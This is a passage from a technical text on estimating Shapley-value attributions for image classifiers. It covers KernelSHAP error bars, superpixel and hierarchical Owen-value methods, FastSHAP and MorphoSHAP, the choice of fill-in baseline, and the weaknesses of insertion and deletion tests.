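These figures don't show that SIM-Shapley is as accurate as KernelSHAP. Fan and colleagues compared its estimates with KernelSHAP's, not with exact values, and a correlation doesn't change if all the attributions are too small by the same factor. The penalty also remains however many batches the method runs, so its estimates can converge to values other than the Shapley values. Part of the saving may come from stopping too early. The stopping rule is based on how much successive estimates vary, but these share most of their data and so vary less than independent estimates would.

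### Choosing a sample size and reading the error bars

With ten features or so, the simplest choice is to evaluate all the masks, which removes the sampling error.

With more features, the size of the sample should depend on the measured error. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error among the attributions is below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest attribution. They use t = 0.01 as an example. Since the error falls with the square root of the sample size, a short run is enough to forecast the total:

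masks needed ≈ masks so far × (current ratio / t)²

Suppose that after 500 masks the largest standard error is 0.02 and the attributions range from −0.1 to 0.4. The ratio of the error to the range is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Reducing this ratio to 0.01 takes 16 times as many masks, or 8,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts of the number of masks needed were too high early in a run and became more accurate as it went on.

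The standard errors can be estimated by splitting the n sampled masks into batches of m and running KernelSHAP separately on each batch. The variance of the estimates across batches, multiplied by m/n, gives the variance for all n masks. The shapr package instead uses the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the masks already evaluated. Both methods should keep paired masks together, because separating them would overstate the error.

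When shapr explains many predictions at once, it stops sampling once the median of their ratios falls below the threshold. Up to half of the ratios may still be above it, so anyone who needs to justify a particular decision should check the standard errors for that case.

An attribution plus or minus two standard errors gives roughly a 95 percent interval for the exact Shapley value. If two features have attributions of 0.20 and 0.18, each with a standard error of 0.01, and their errors are unrelated, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the ranking could easily be wrong. The errors are usually slightly related, because the attributions have a fixed total and if one is too high, others must be too low. With only two features, the standard error of the difference would be 0.02. It is safer to compute the difference in each batch and measure how much it varies.

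These intervals cover only the error from sampling masks. They leave out the error from averaging over a limited number of background records, unless each batch also uses its own records. They are also computed for one chosen value function, and sampling more masks would not reduce the difference between a feature's marginal and conditional attributions.

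## Dividing an image into features, and what it costs

A 224 × 224 photograph, a standard input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. If every pixel is a feature, the number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, typically cuts the same photograph into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, which form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions. A typical segmentation into 50 superpixels still gives about 10¹⁵ coalitions.

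### From masks to seconds

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) ran KernelSHAP with 50 superpixels and 1,024 masks per photograph. Each photograph took 0.42 seconds on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, or about 2,400 masked images per second. At that speed, evaluating every coalition of the 50 superpixels would take almost 15,000 years.

Sampling is feasible, but its cost grows with the number of features. Permutation sampling takes M − 1 evaluations per order, so 100 orders cost the following:

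| Features | Number | Evaluations | Time at 2,400 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | 50 | 4,900 | 2 seconds |
| Patches | 196 | 19,500 | 8 seconds |
| Pixels | 50,176 | 5 million | 35 minutes |

These times assume a single fill-in, such as grey, and grow in proportion to the number of background photographs.

Even after 35 minutes, the attributions for an image would be mostly noise. If they sum to 1, the average pixel's attribution is about 0.00002. Even if a pixel's marginal contributions had a standard deviation of only 0.001, the standard error after 100 orders would be 0.0001, five times the average attribution. KernelSHAP is no better suited to single pixels, because it needs at least 50,175 masks before its equations have a unique solution, and their matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

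Finer segmentations also take more computation. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 superpixels and used 50,000 random orders to estimate how pairs of superpixels interact. Every 1,000 orders took about an hour on a supercomputer with Nvidia A100 processors, because each order required tens of thousands of evaluations. Plain Shapley values need only 246 evaluations per order, but 50,000 orders would still require 12.3 million evaluations, which would take almost an hour and a half at the same speed.

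A digitised tissue slide can have billions of pixels. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), methods that sample random masks need thousands of evaluations per slide. Pathology studies that use SHAP assign attributions to cells, glands or tissue regions, so the quality of the explanation depends on how well these are defined.

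### Superpixels and KernelSHAP

The simplest remedy is to segment the photograph once and run KernelSHAP on the superpixels. With 50 superpixels, 100 masks keep or remove exactly one of them and 2,450 keep or remove exactly two. A budget of 1,024 masks covers all of the first 100, but the software has to sample from the 2,450 and from the masks that keep three to 47 superpixels.

The result approximates the Shapley values of a game whose 50 players are the superpixels, so all of Shapley's conditions hold for superpixels, up to sampling error, but not for pixels. If a superpixel contains part of a dog's ear and some of the lawn behind it, they share one attribution, and sampling more masks can't separate their contributions.

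Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that dividing an image too finely can break up the evidence for a class until no single region changes the output much, while dividing it too coarsely merges evidence with background. They search for a small set of decisive regions instead of computing Shapley values. One of their methods first tests coarse groups, alone and in pairs, and then continues searching among 64 fine regions.

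### Different regions make a different game

Suppose a bird classifier outputs 1 if the head, body and tail are all visible, and 0 otherwise. If each part is a separate region, each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If the segmentation merges the head and body, the game has only two players, and each gets 1/2. The tail's attribution rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the total for the head and body falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model and the photograph are the same.

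Both answers are exact Shapley values that add up to 1. Both therefore satisfy local accuracy, so that axiom gives no reason to prefer either. The two segmentations would give consistent attributions if the model had no interactions among three or more regions. Then the Shapley value would split the effect of each interaction equally between two regions, and merging regions would add up their shares. Image classifiers probably have many larger interactions, so attributions from different segmentations are not directly comparable.

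The choice of segmentation algorithm can affect how well LIME's explanations match human judgement. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) used LIME to explain a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they compared LIME's most important superpixel with the area that people had marked as relevant. The average overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.52 with LIME's default segmentation, quickshift, and 0.98 with compact watershed. Part of the gap comes from tuning, because they
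had adjusted compact watershed's settings to maximise the overlap, and quickshift reached 0.89 when tuned the same way. The human markings are also only a guess at what the network used.

The experiment by Telnoff and colleagues on scanned documents is more informative because the data set has a known flaw. Many of the documents carry a printed identification code that gives away the class, and earlier research found that 25 to 50 percent of predictions rely on such codes. Telnoff and colleagues compared ordinary superpixels with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the printed text.

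| Regions | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Fit of the linear model (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

The insertion score is high if the model's output rises quickly as the top-ranked regions are added to a blank image, and the deletion score is low if the output falls quickly as those regions are removed from the original image.

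Telnoff and colleagues then checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the identification code first in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. An analyst who saw only the superpixel explanations would probably have missed the flaw.

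The comparison favours text boxes because it covers only documents where the code ranked first using them. It leaves out cases where SLIC revealed a code that the text boxes missed. Still, the ten failures are real, and KernelSHAP would have to work with the same merged regions.

### Trees of regions and Owen values

The shap library's partition explainer uses a tree of regions instead of a single segmentation. The whole image is the root, each region splits into two smaller ones, and the explainer refines only the regions that seem to matter. It computes Owen values, a version of the Shapley value that Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 for players who belong to fixed groups.

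The Owen value uses only the orders that keep each branch of the tree together, whereas the Shapley value uses all of them. If regions 1 and 2 are in one branch and 3 and 4 are in the other, the order 1, 2, 4, 3 counts, but 1, 3, 2, 4 doesn't, because region 3 interrupts the first branch. Only 8 of the 24 orders qualify, and they require 10 of the 14 coalitions between the empty and the full one. The four unused coalitions contain one region from each branch.

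Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation as a recursion. Let region T split into T₁, which contains pixel i, and T₂, and let Q be the set of regions outside T that are currently present. Then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

The formula evaluates T₁ once without its sibling and once with it. When a region doesn't split further, its pixels share v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) equally. The Owen value of pixel i is the formula's result for the whole image with Q empty.

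The tree can change the attributions. Suppose the model outputs 1 only if regions 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and region 4 has no effect.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Owen value, branches {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Owen value, branches {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Regions 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, but the one that shares a branch with the irrelevant region gets twice as much as each of the others, so the Owen value violates symmetry. It keeps the other properties as long as the tree is fixed, because it averages over a fixed set of orders and Fisher's argument about weighted orders applies. If the model has only two-way interactions, the Owen and Shapley values are equal for any tree that splits regions in two, because each member of a pair comes last in half of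 the permitted orders.

### The price of going deeper

Computing Owen values for a complete tree with d levels of splits takes

(2/3) × (4ᵈ − 1)

evaluations, according to the recursion in *ShapBPT* (the closed formula printed there has d − 1 where it should have d). A tree with 64 regions has six levels and needs 2,730 evaluations. A tree that goes down to single pixels would need about 1.7 billion, or eight days at 2,400 per second.

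The partition explainer therefore works with a budget:

1. Evaluate the complete image and the empty one.
2. Pick the region with the largest estimated attribution and split it in two. This takes two new evaluations.
3. Repeat step 2 until the budget runs out.
4. Divide the attribution of each unsplit region equally among its pixels.

Each level doubles the number of backgrounds the software has to test a region against, because every sibling along the way can be present or absent. Following just one branch down to 1/256 of the image takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 256 = 510 evaluations.

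Local accuracy holds exactly however many splits the software makes, because each split only redistributes a region's total between its two parts. But the other guarantees do not hold for pixels in unsplit regions. If a region consists of one pixel that matters and one that doesn't, each gets half the credit until the software separates them. An irrelevant pixel can also gain or lose credit when the model changes, just because the software splits different regions.

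The partition explainer cuts each region in half along its longer side. Objects rarely line up with these cuts, so outlining one takes many levels. Rashid and colleagues, who also developed the stratified sampling for LIME, instead build the tree from the image. Their method starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the lowest score:

(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter

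where all three quantities describe the merged region. Uniform patches of colour therefore merge early, and the first cuts from the top tend to follow visible edges. After that, the method splits regions in the same way as the partition explainer.

They tested the idea on an artificial model that outputs the share of an object's pixels that are visible. This model is additive, so its Owen values equal its Shapley values for any tree, and the only error comes from regions still unsplit when the budget ran out. The colour-based tree traced the object better than the halving tree at every budget they tried. This is good evidence that it finds outlines sooner, at least for objects whose edges lie where the colour changes.

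The advantage is less clear for real classifiers. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared both trees on five image collections, averaging over three networks. The colour-based tree had the better deletion score on four of the five collections, while the halving tree had the better insertion score on four. On ImageNet photographs, the colour-based tree scored 0.175 for deletion, where lower is better, against the halving tree's 0.280. For insertion, where higher is better, it scored 0.792 against 0.847.

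People seem to prefer explanations that follow outlines. In a study by Rashid and colleagues, 20 graduate students ranked four kinds of map for four images each. They put the colour-based tree first in 51 percent of cases and the halving tree first in 6 percent. They said they liked the colour-based tree's crisp shapes, but this preference doesn't show that its map describes the model correctly.

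### Searching only the relevant quarters

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) avoids the growing number of backgrounds by treating each region as a separate small game. Its method, h-Shap, divides the image into quarters and computes their exact Shapley values from 16 evaluations. It then repeats the process inside every quarter whose value exceeds a threshold, with the rest of the image removed. Finally, it divides a total of 1 equally among the relevant regions and assigns zero to everything else.

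h-Shap needs at most 16 × k × log₄(n) evaluations to find k relevant regions among n. It would need at most 1,280 evaluations to locate ten relevant pixels in a 256 × 256 image.

The results are exact Shapley values if the model detects something that any one region can show by itself, such as an infected cell in a blood smear. One infected cell is enough for a positive result, so all the infected cells are interchangeable and should get equal shares. The method fails when the evidence has to be combined. If a classifier needs both a beak in one quarter and a wing in another, both quarters get 0.5 in the first round. In the second round, h-Shap evaluates each quarter with the other one missing, so the output is always 0 and the search ends without finding either the beak or the wing.

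### Shortcuts through the network

Unlike KernelSHAP, which uses only the network's outputs, some methods use its internals to produce an attribution for every pixel. One of these is Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017 and which builds on DeepLIFT's backward pass through the layers. It compares the image with each of many background images, using a simple rule to divide credit at each unit of the network, and averages the results. With 100 background images, it takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes to cover all 50,176 pixels.

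The attributions add up to the right total for each background image, so local accuracy holds. But combining correct attributions for single units doesn't give the correct attributions for the network. For example, a unit might output 2a + b − 2 if this is positive and 0 otherwise, where a and b are both 1 in the image and 0 in the background. The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. From the background to the image, the sum inside the unit rises by 3 and the output rises by 1, so Deep SHAP passes on a third of each feature's contribution to the sum. This gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b, which violates symmetry.

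The shap library also has a gradient-based method, which extends integrated gradients to many background images by sampling random points between them and the original. Its attributions satisfy local accuracy only approximately with a finite sample. With an unlimited sample they satisfy it exactly, but they can still differ from Shapley values because the method changes all the pixels gradually and together. For the model a²b, with the same image and background, it also gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b, whereas the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

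These methods need access to the network and a suitable rule or gradient for each of its operations. They are also not always faster. In tests by Prabhakaran and colleagues, integrated gradients took an average of 1.64 seconds per ImageNet photograph, twice as long as KernelSHAP with 50 superpixels.

### Networks that learn to produce attributions

If a hospital has to explain thousands of scans from the same model, it can train a second network to produce the attributions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, showed how to do this without computing any Shapley values for the training data. They use the regression behind KernelSHAP as the training objective:

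1. Pick an image x, a class y and a mask z, drawing the mask in proportion to the Shapley kernel.
2. Have the explainer network produce a list of attributions φ from the image.
3. Compute the squared error [v(z) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼzⱼ]².
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the error, and repeat with new images and masks.

An explainer outputs exact Shapley values if it is flexible enough and reaches the lowest possible error with its attributions constrained to the right total. FastSHAP enforces that total by dividing any shortfall equally among the attributions. This changes them to the nearest list of values with the right total. Because the true Shapley values also have that total, the correction brings the list as a whole closer to them.

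Local accuracy therefore holds exactly, but symmetry, consistency and a score of zero for null features hold only to the extent that the explainer has learned them. Each version of a model also needs its own explainer, so an auditor comparing two versions can't easily tell a change in the model from a difference in how the explainers were trained.

By default, FastSHAP also trains a surrogate model for masked inputs, so its attributions approximate the conditional version. The surrogate also removes the need to average over background images. Jethani and colleagues obtained accurate estimates with other value functions as well.

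On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of one pass through FastSHAP's explainer, not counting the evaluations used to train the explainer. Training on 10,000 images for 50 rounds, with 32 masks per image in each round, would take 16 million evaluations, as many as explaining 15,625 images with KernelSHAP at 1,024 masks each. FastSHAP is therefore worth training for a model that many people will query, but not for investigating a handful of mistakes. A single pass also gives no standard error, so it makes sense to check a few images with a long run of KernelSHAP.

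*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) applies the same approach to vision transformers. Its method, ViT Shapley, outperformed various attention-based and gradient-based explanations on several accuracy measures. Extending it to superpixels or other groups of patches remained future work.

### Shapes as features

MorphoSHAP keeps KernelSHAP but replaces superpixels with shapes. It finds connected areas that are brighter or darker than their surroundings, at every level of brightness, and fills any holes in them. It then labels each shape by size and form, for example as a small circle or a large elongated structure, and computes an attribution for it. Unlike a superpixel's number, a label such as "small circle" has the same meaning in every photograph, so a user can compare explanations across photographs.

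Pixels that belong to no shape stay visible in every mask. If the snow behind a husky were outside all the shapes, its effect would go into the base value and no attribution would reveal it. Shapes can also lie inside one another, and a pixel stays visible if any shape that contains it is present. Suppose a model's output depends only on whether a clock face is visible, and the shapes are the face and a larger rectangle around it. Either shape makes the face visible, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although the rest of the rectangle is irrelevant.

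Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with KernelSHAP on 50 SLIC superpixels, averaging over three networks.

| Images | Insertion, superpixels | Insertion, shapes | Deletion, superpixels | Deletion, shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.736 | 0.876 | 0.223 | 0.126 |
| Galaxies | 0.776 | 0.876 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| Satellite images | 0.616 | 0.885 | 0.364 | 0.116 |
| Birds | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.337 | 0.257 |
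| Tissue | 0.445 | 0.820 | 0.157 | 0.144 |

Shapes did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but the test gives them an advantage. It restores or removes one shape at a time for MorphoSHAP and one superpixel at a time for KernelSHAP. A single shape can cover half of the photograph, so the first step may change the output far more for MorphoSHAP than for KernelSHAP, where it affects only one superpixel out of 50. A fairer test would compare the methods after restoring or removing the same number of pixels.

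MorphoSHAP was also faster than the other methods that work by masking. The times below are in seconds per ImageNet photograph.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | ConvNeXt-Tiny (a convolutional network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 3.05 | 1.08 |
| KernelSHAP, 50 superpixels | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| ShapBPT | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

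MorphoSHAP took less than a quarter of KernelSHAP's time on ResNet-50, even though both could use up to 1,024 masks. This is most likely because many photographs contain only seven or eight usable shapes. Eight shapes form only 256 coalitions, so the software can stop after evaluating them all.

This would also explain why the scores stop improving with more samples. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that the insertion and deletion scores level off after 1,024 samples, but their numbers level off much earlier. The insertion score rose from 0.871 with 32 samples to 0.875 with 128, and the deletion score fell from 0.264 with 32 samples to 0.244 with 256. Neither changed again up to 4,096. If 256 masks already cover every coalition of a typical photograph's shapes, more samples add no information. The result is therefore not evidence that 1,024 masks are enough for 50 superpixels.

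## What an image attribution map shows, and how it is tested

After dividing an image into regions, the user has to choose a fill-in for the removed regions. This choice can reduce a large attribution to zero or reverse its sign. It also affects most of the usual tests of attribution maps, because they remove regions too.

### How a region can score zero although the model relies on it

Suppose a model measures how dark one region of a photograph is, from 0 for white to 1 for black, and ignores the rest of the image. The region is a uniform dark grey, for which the model outputs 0.9. SHAP and LIME (without a penalty) both give the region an attribution equal to its darkness minus the darkness of the fill-in.

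| Fill-in | Output without the region | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The region's own mean colour | 0.9 | 0 |
| Black | 1 | −0.1 |

More sampling would not change the zero in the third row. If removing a region does not change the image, the region's marginal contribution to every coalition is zero, so the null-feature condition requires an attribution of zero. Local accuracy also holds, because the 0.9 is now part of the base value. A map can therefore satisfy all of Shapley's conditions and still assign zero to the only region that matters.

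*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels et al., 2020) shows the same effect with integrated gradients on Inception V4. With a black fill-in, black pixels get no credit even if they make up the object, such as the dark body of a killer whale. Any other single fill-in colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. The problem also occurs outside images. If a patient's blood sugar level is zero and the fill-in is also zero, blood sugar gets no credit for a prediction of high risk, although such a level would be fatal.

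### Grey, mean colour, blur and inpainting

Covering a region with a single fixed colour hides it well, but leaves flat, sharp-edged patches that were absent from the network's training images. Innani and colleagues note that solid patches on a tissue slide don't resemble real tissue and distort the attributions.

By default, LIME fills each hidden superpixel with its mean colour, which blends in better because it hides less. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels while covering more and more of an image. Mean colours changed the model's prediction less than any single colour did, and the gap grew with the number of superpixels, because small superpixels are more uniform. If each superpixel is a single pixel, its mean colour is its original colour, so every attribution is zero. Comparing LIME with its default fill-in to SHAP with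 a grey one would therefore partly compare the fill-ins.

Blurring removes fine detail but leaves smooth areas almost unchanged. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this shifts credit towards pixels that differ from their neighbours. A clear sky would get little credit even if the model relied on it.

They also tried filling in with pixels from many training images and averaging the results. This keeps any single colour from being invisible, but the attributions need more samples to stabilise. For methods that remove whole regions, a patch from another photograph can also introduce a new object.

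Inpainting uses a generative network to continue the surroundings into the gap, which brings the result closer to the conditional value function. Lindl and colleagues used it to explain a photograph that a classifier had labelled "band-aid". They first tried eight simple fill-ins, including black, the superpixel's mean colour and colours taken from its neighbours or the image border, but LIME didn't rank the band-aid first with any of them. It did with LaMa, an inpainting network. They chose this example because ordinary LIME fails on it, but it shows that a better colour isn't always enough, because a flat patch in the shape of an object can still reveal what the object is.

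Inpainting can also put the object back. In another photograph, the superpixels left a thin edge around some rose hips, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from it. After Lindl and colleagues widened the removed area by eight pixels, LaMa painted background instead and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more similar. LaMa scored 6.7, mean colours 30.5 and an older inpainting network 56.5. But the reference set contained the same 10,000 photographs that they had altered, so an inpainter that restored every object perfectly would have scored close to zero. The scores show that LaMa's images look natural, but they don't measure whether LaMa removed the evidence.

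The husky classifier that relied on snow is a hard case for inpainting. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Back to the Baseline* that an inpainter would replace both the snow and the dog with snow. Removing the background then changes almost nothing, although the model depends on it entirely.

### When the network reacts to the hole

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how classifiers respond to the fill-in that replaces removed pixels in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. The network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares. Predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of the new predictions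 were unrelated to the original content.

LIME and SHAP both depend heavily on images with more than a quarter of their area missing. If a photograph is divided into 100 equal superpixels, nearly all the masks that LIME's software draws remove more than 25 of them. Such masks also carry about 60 percent of the Shapley kernel's finite weight.

Jain and colleagues tested how much this affects explanations by running LIME with eight different fill-in colours and comparing the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed with each other only slightly more than random maps did. The experiment did not include SHAP, but KernelSHAP would also fit its attributions to the same kind of distorted outputs.

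A vision transformer needs no fill-in colour because it takes a list of patches with their positions, and the software can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. The explanations can't vary with the choice of fill-in colour, but that consistency isn't evidence that they are right. The method also removes only whole patches, so a superpixel that cuts through a patch can't be removed exactly.

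Training convolutional networks with half of the patches missing reduced the problem considerably. However, this produces a different model, so someone who has to explain a classifier already in use can't assume the retrained one relies on the same evidence.

Picard and colleagues looked for a better fill-in. They scored 11 existing ones on how much they weaken the network's outputs and how far the altered image lies from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. None did well on both, and the ones that removed the most information produced the strangest images. For most of the fill-ins, the network also confidently predicted a class for an image containing only fill-in, so they were not neutral.

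Their alternative is an image optimised so that the inputs to a particular network's last layer are all zero. It gave a better balance than the other fill-ins. But the image is optimised as a whole, while a mask pastes only pieces of it into a photograph. Each network also needs its own fill-in, which complicates comparisons between networks.

LIME has an advantage here if it samples close to the original image. When it keeps each region with probability 0.9 (a kernel width of about 0.67 if the weights factorize), it removes only a tenth of the image on average. SHAP can't do the same, because local accuracy requires its attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output on the original image and its output on an image with no original regions left.

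### What one number per region leaves out

Even with a perfect fill-in, an attribution map doesn't show which regions work together. Suppose each of three regions adds 1 to a model's output. In a second model, region 1 adds 1, while regions 2 and 3 together add 2 if both are visible and nothing otherwise. Every Shapley value is 1 in both models, so the maps are identical. But hiding only region 2 lowers the output by 1 in the first model and by 2 in the second.

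*Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, measures how much the attributions leave out, and this example is adapted from one in that paper. Starting from no symptoms, fever and cough can be added in either order. Fever gets credit for the change in the sickness score when it is added, and zero credit when cough is added. If the symptoms did not interact, fever's total would be the same in both orders. Here it is 5 if fever is added first and −3 if it is added second.

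The method then uses least squares to find the closest list of four numbers for which the two totals agree. The difference between the original list and this one is the Shapley residual.

| Step | Credit to fever | Closest list with equal totals | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add fever first | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Then add cough | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Add cough first | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Then add fever | −3 | −1 | −2 |

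In the third column, both routes add up to 1, fever's Shapley value. The residual has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of 4, compared with 5.8 for fever's original credits. Fever's attribution therefore leaves out most of what fever does in this model.

A feature that doesn't interact with other features has a residual of zero. Residuals can also be computed for groups. In the second three-region model, regions 2 and 3 each have a nonzero residual, but the pair's residual is zero, which shows that they interact only with each other.

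Interactions can also cancel out, as they did for the risk classifier whose deciding feature got an attribution of zero. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar admissions model, in which gender affects the decision but has an attribution of zero. The residual is not zero in either case, so it would reveal the influence.

Computing exact residuals requires evaluating every coalition, which is infeasible for 50 superpixels. It is manageable for ten regions, which have 1,024 coalitions and 5,120 steps that each add one region to a coalition. For finer maps, the error left over from KernelSHAP's fit is a rough sign that regions interact, but it doesn't show which ones.

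An attribution map also shows where the evidence is but not what it is. High scores on a dog's back could reflect the fur's colour, its texture or the outline. The sepia detector described by Ribeiro and colleagues is an extreme case. Suppose its output is the share of the photograph with a sepia tone, and the fill-in is grey. If an entirely sepia photograph is divided into 50 equal superpixels, each correctly gets a Shapley value of 0.02, and the uniform map doesn't show that the model responds to tone. To find the property, the user has to change it directly, for instance by converting the photograph to black and white and running the model again.

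Finally, a high score describes only the model. Innani and colleagues separate two questions that people often merge: whether a region influences the prediction, and whether the explanation matches what pathologists know about the disease. If a network grades tumours by artefacts at the edge of a slide, a map that highlights those artefacts would pass the first test and fail the second. The map would be correct about the network and useful for finding the fault, but it would give no information about what causes the tumour.

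### Insertion and deletion curves

The insertion and deletion scores in the previous section come from the most common tests of a map. The tester goes through the regions in order of attribution, either restoring them to an image made entirely of fill-in (insertion) or removing them from the original (deletion), and averages the model's output over the steps.

Maps score better on these tests when they use the same fill-in as the test. For example, suppose a model adds the darkness of region A to three times the darkness of region B. If A has a darkness of 0.9 and B has a darkness of 0.6, the output is 2.7.

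| Fill-in | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.9 | 1.8 | B |
| Mid-grey | 0.4 | 0.3 | A |

If the deletion test paints regions white, removing B first lowers the output to 0.9, while removing A first lowers it only to 1.8. If the test paints them grey, removing A first lowers the output slightly more, to 2.3 rather than 2.4. Each map scores better on the test that uses the same fill-in. This is true of any linear model, because the drop from removing a region equals its attribution. LIME and SHAP therefore score the same on linear models if they use the same fill-in.

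Picard and colleagues prove a related result for linear models. When the deletion test replaces pixels with black, integrated gradients and three other methods achieve the best possible score. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, the best ranking depends only on the gradient, not on the original pixel values.

The effect also appears in real networks. Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images using integrated gradients with several fill-ins. The blurred fill-in did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. When they removed a box around the centre of each map's highest scores, all the maps did only slightly better than random ones, probably because most photographs have their subject in the middle.

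Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using 11 fill-ins and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion rankings changed considerably with the fill-in. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, since the curve starts with a blank image. A method can therefore score well by first restoring the parts that most quickly make the image look normal. This may be another reason for MorphoSHAP's high insertion scores.

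The deletion test has a similar weakness on convolutional networks. Jain and colleagues removed the regions ranked highest by each of four LIME maps: the network's own map, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four flipped predictions at about the same rate. On a vision transformer that dropped the removed patches from its input, the network's own map was clearly the best, followed by the one from the same architecture with a different seed. A deletion score should therefore always be reported with the score of a random ranking. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) raises a similar concern about tests that remove single pixels, because isolated missing pixels can disrupt a network regardless of the information they carried.

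Even with a perfect fill-in, restoring regions in order of their Shapley values may not give the highest average output. Suppose a blood smear has four infected cells, any one of which raises the output by 1 with no further increase from the others, and a separate region that adds 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.25 for each cell and 0.3 for the separate region. Restoring the separate region first and then the cells gives outputs of 0.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.3, an average of 1.1. Restoring one cell first, then the separate region, and then the other cells gives an average of 1.24. No method that satisfies symmetry can produce this better order, because it must give all four cells the same score.

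This helps explain why methods that search for the best order score highest on these benchmarks. Gu and colleagues repeatedly choose regions that maximise the output on the visible part of the image, which is also what an insertion curve measures. On ResNet-101 with 64 regions, their best version had a higher insertion score than a simpler search (0.848 against 0.841) but a worse deletion score (0.142 against 0.130). A high insertion score is a good reason to use such a method to find a small set of regions that suffices for a prediction, but not to prefer it for dividing credit among all the regions.

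Some tests do not fill in removed parts of the image. Lindl and colleagues crop the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted regions, enlarge it, and check whether the network still recognises the class. They report better results for LaMa than for LIME's default and the older inpainting method. However, the crop favours evidence concentrated in one place over evidence split between opposite corners.

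Another test removes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images, retrains the network, and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining lets the network adapt to the values that replace the removed pixels. But as Sturmfels and colleagues explain, if a model uses only one of two strongly correlated features, removing that feature may not reduce accuracy, because the retrained model switches to the other. A correct explanation of the original model would then fail the test.

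### The MNIST test of 2017

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP and LIME on images in their original paper, using MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They used each method to choose which 20 percent of the pixels to mask to change a network's prediction from 8 to 3, then measured the change in the log odds between the two classes. They repeated this on 20 random images and also tested two versions of DeepLIFT. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, and they altered LIME to treat every pixel of the digit as its own region to improve its performance.

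They concluded that methods closer to Shapley values did better. The test was reasonable for its time, but it is weak evidence about how the methods perform on photographs. Erasing part of the left side of an 8 leaves something close to a real 3, so the fill-in causes far fewer problems than a grey patch on a photo of a dog. Few users would have the computing time for 50,000 samples per image, and 20 images of one digit are a small sample. The test also amounts to a single point on a deletion curve, so it measures how well a ranking switches a prediction, not whether the individual attributions are right.

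### Tests with a planted answer

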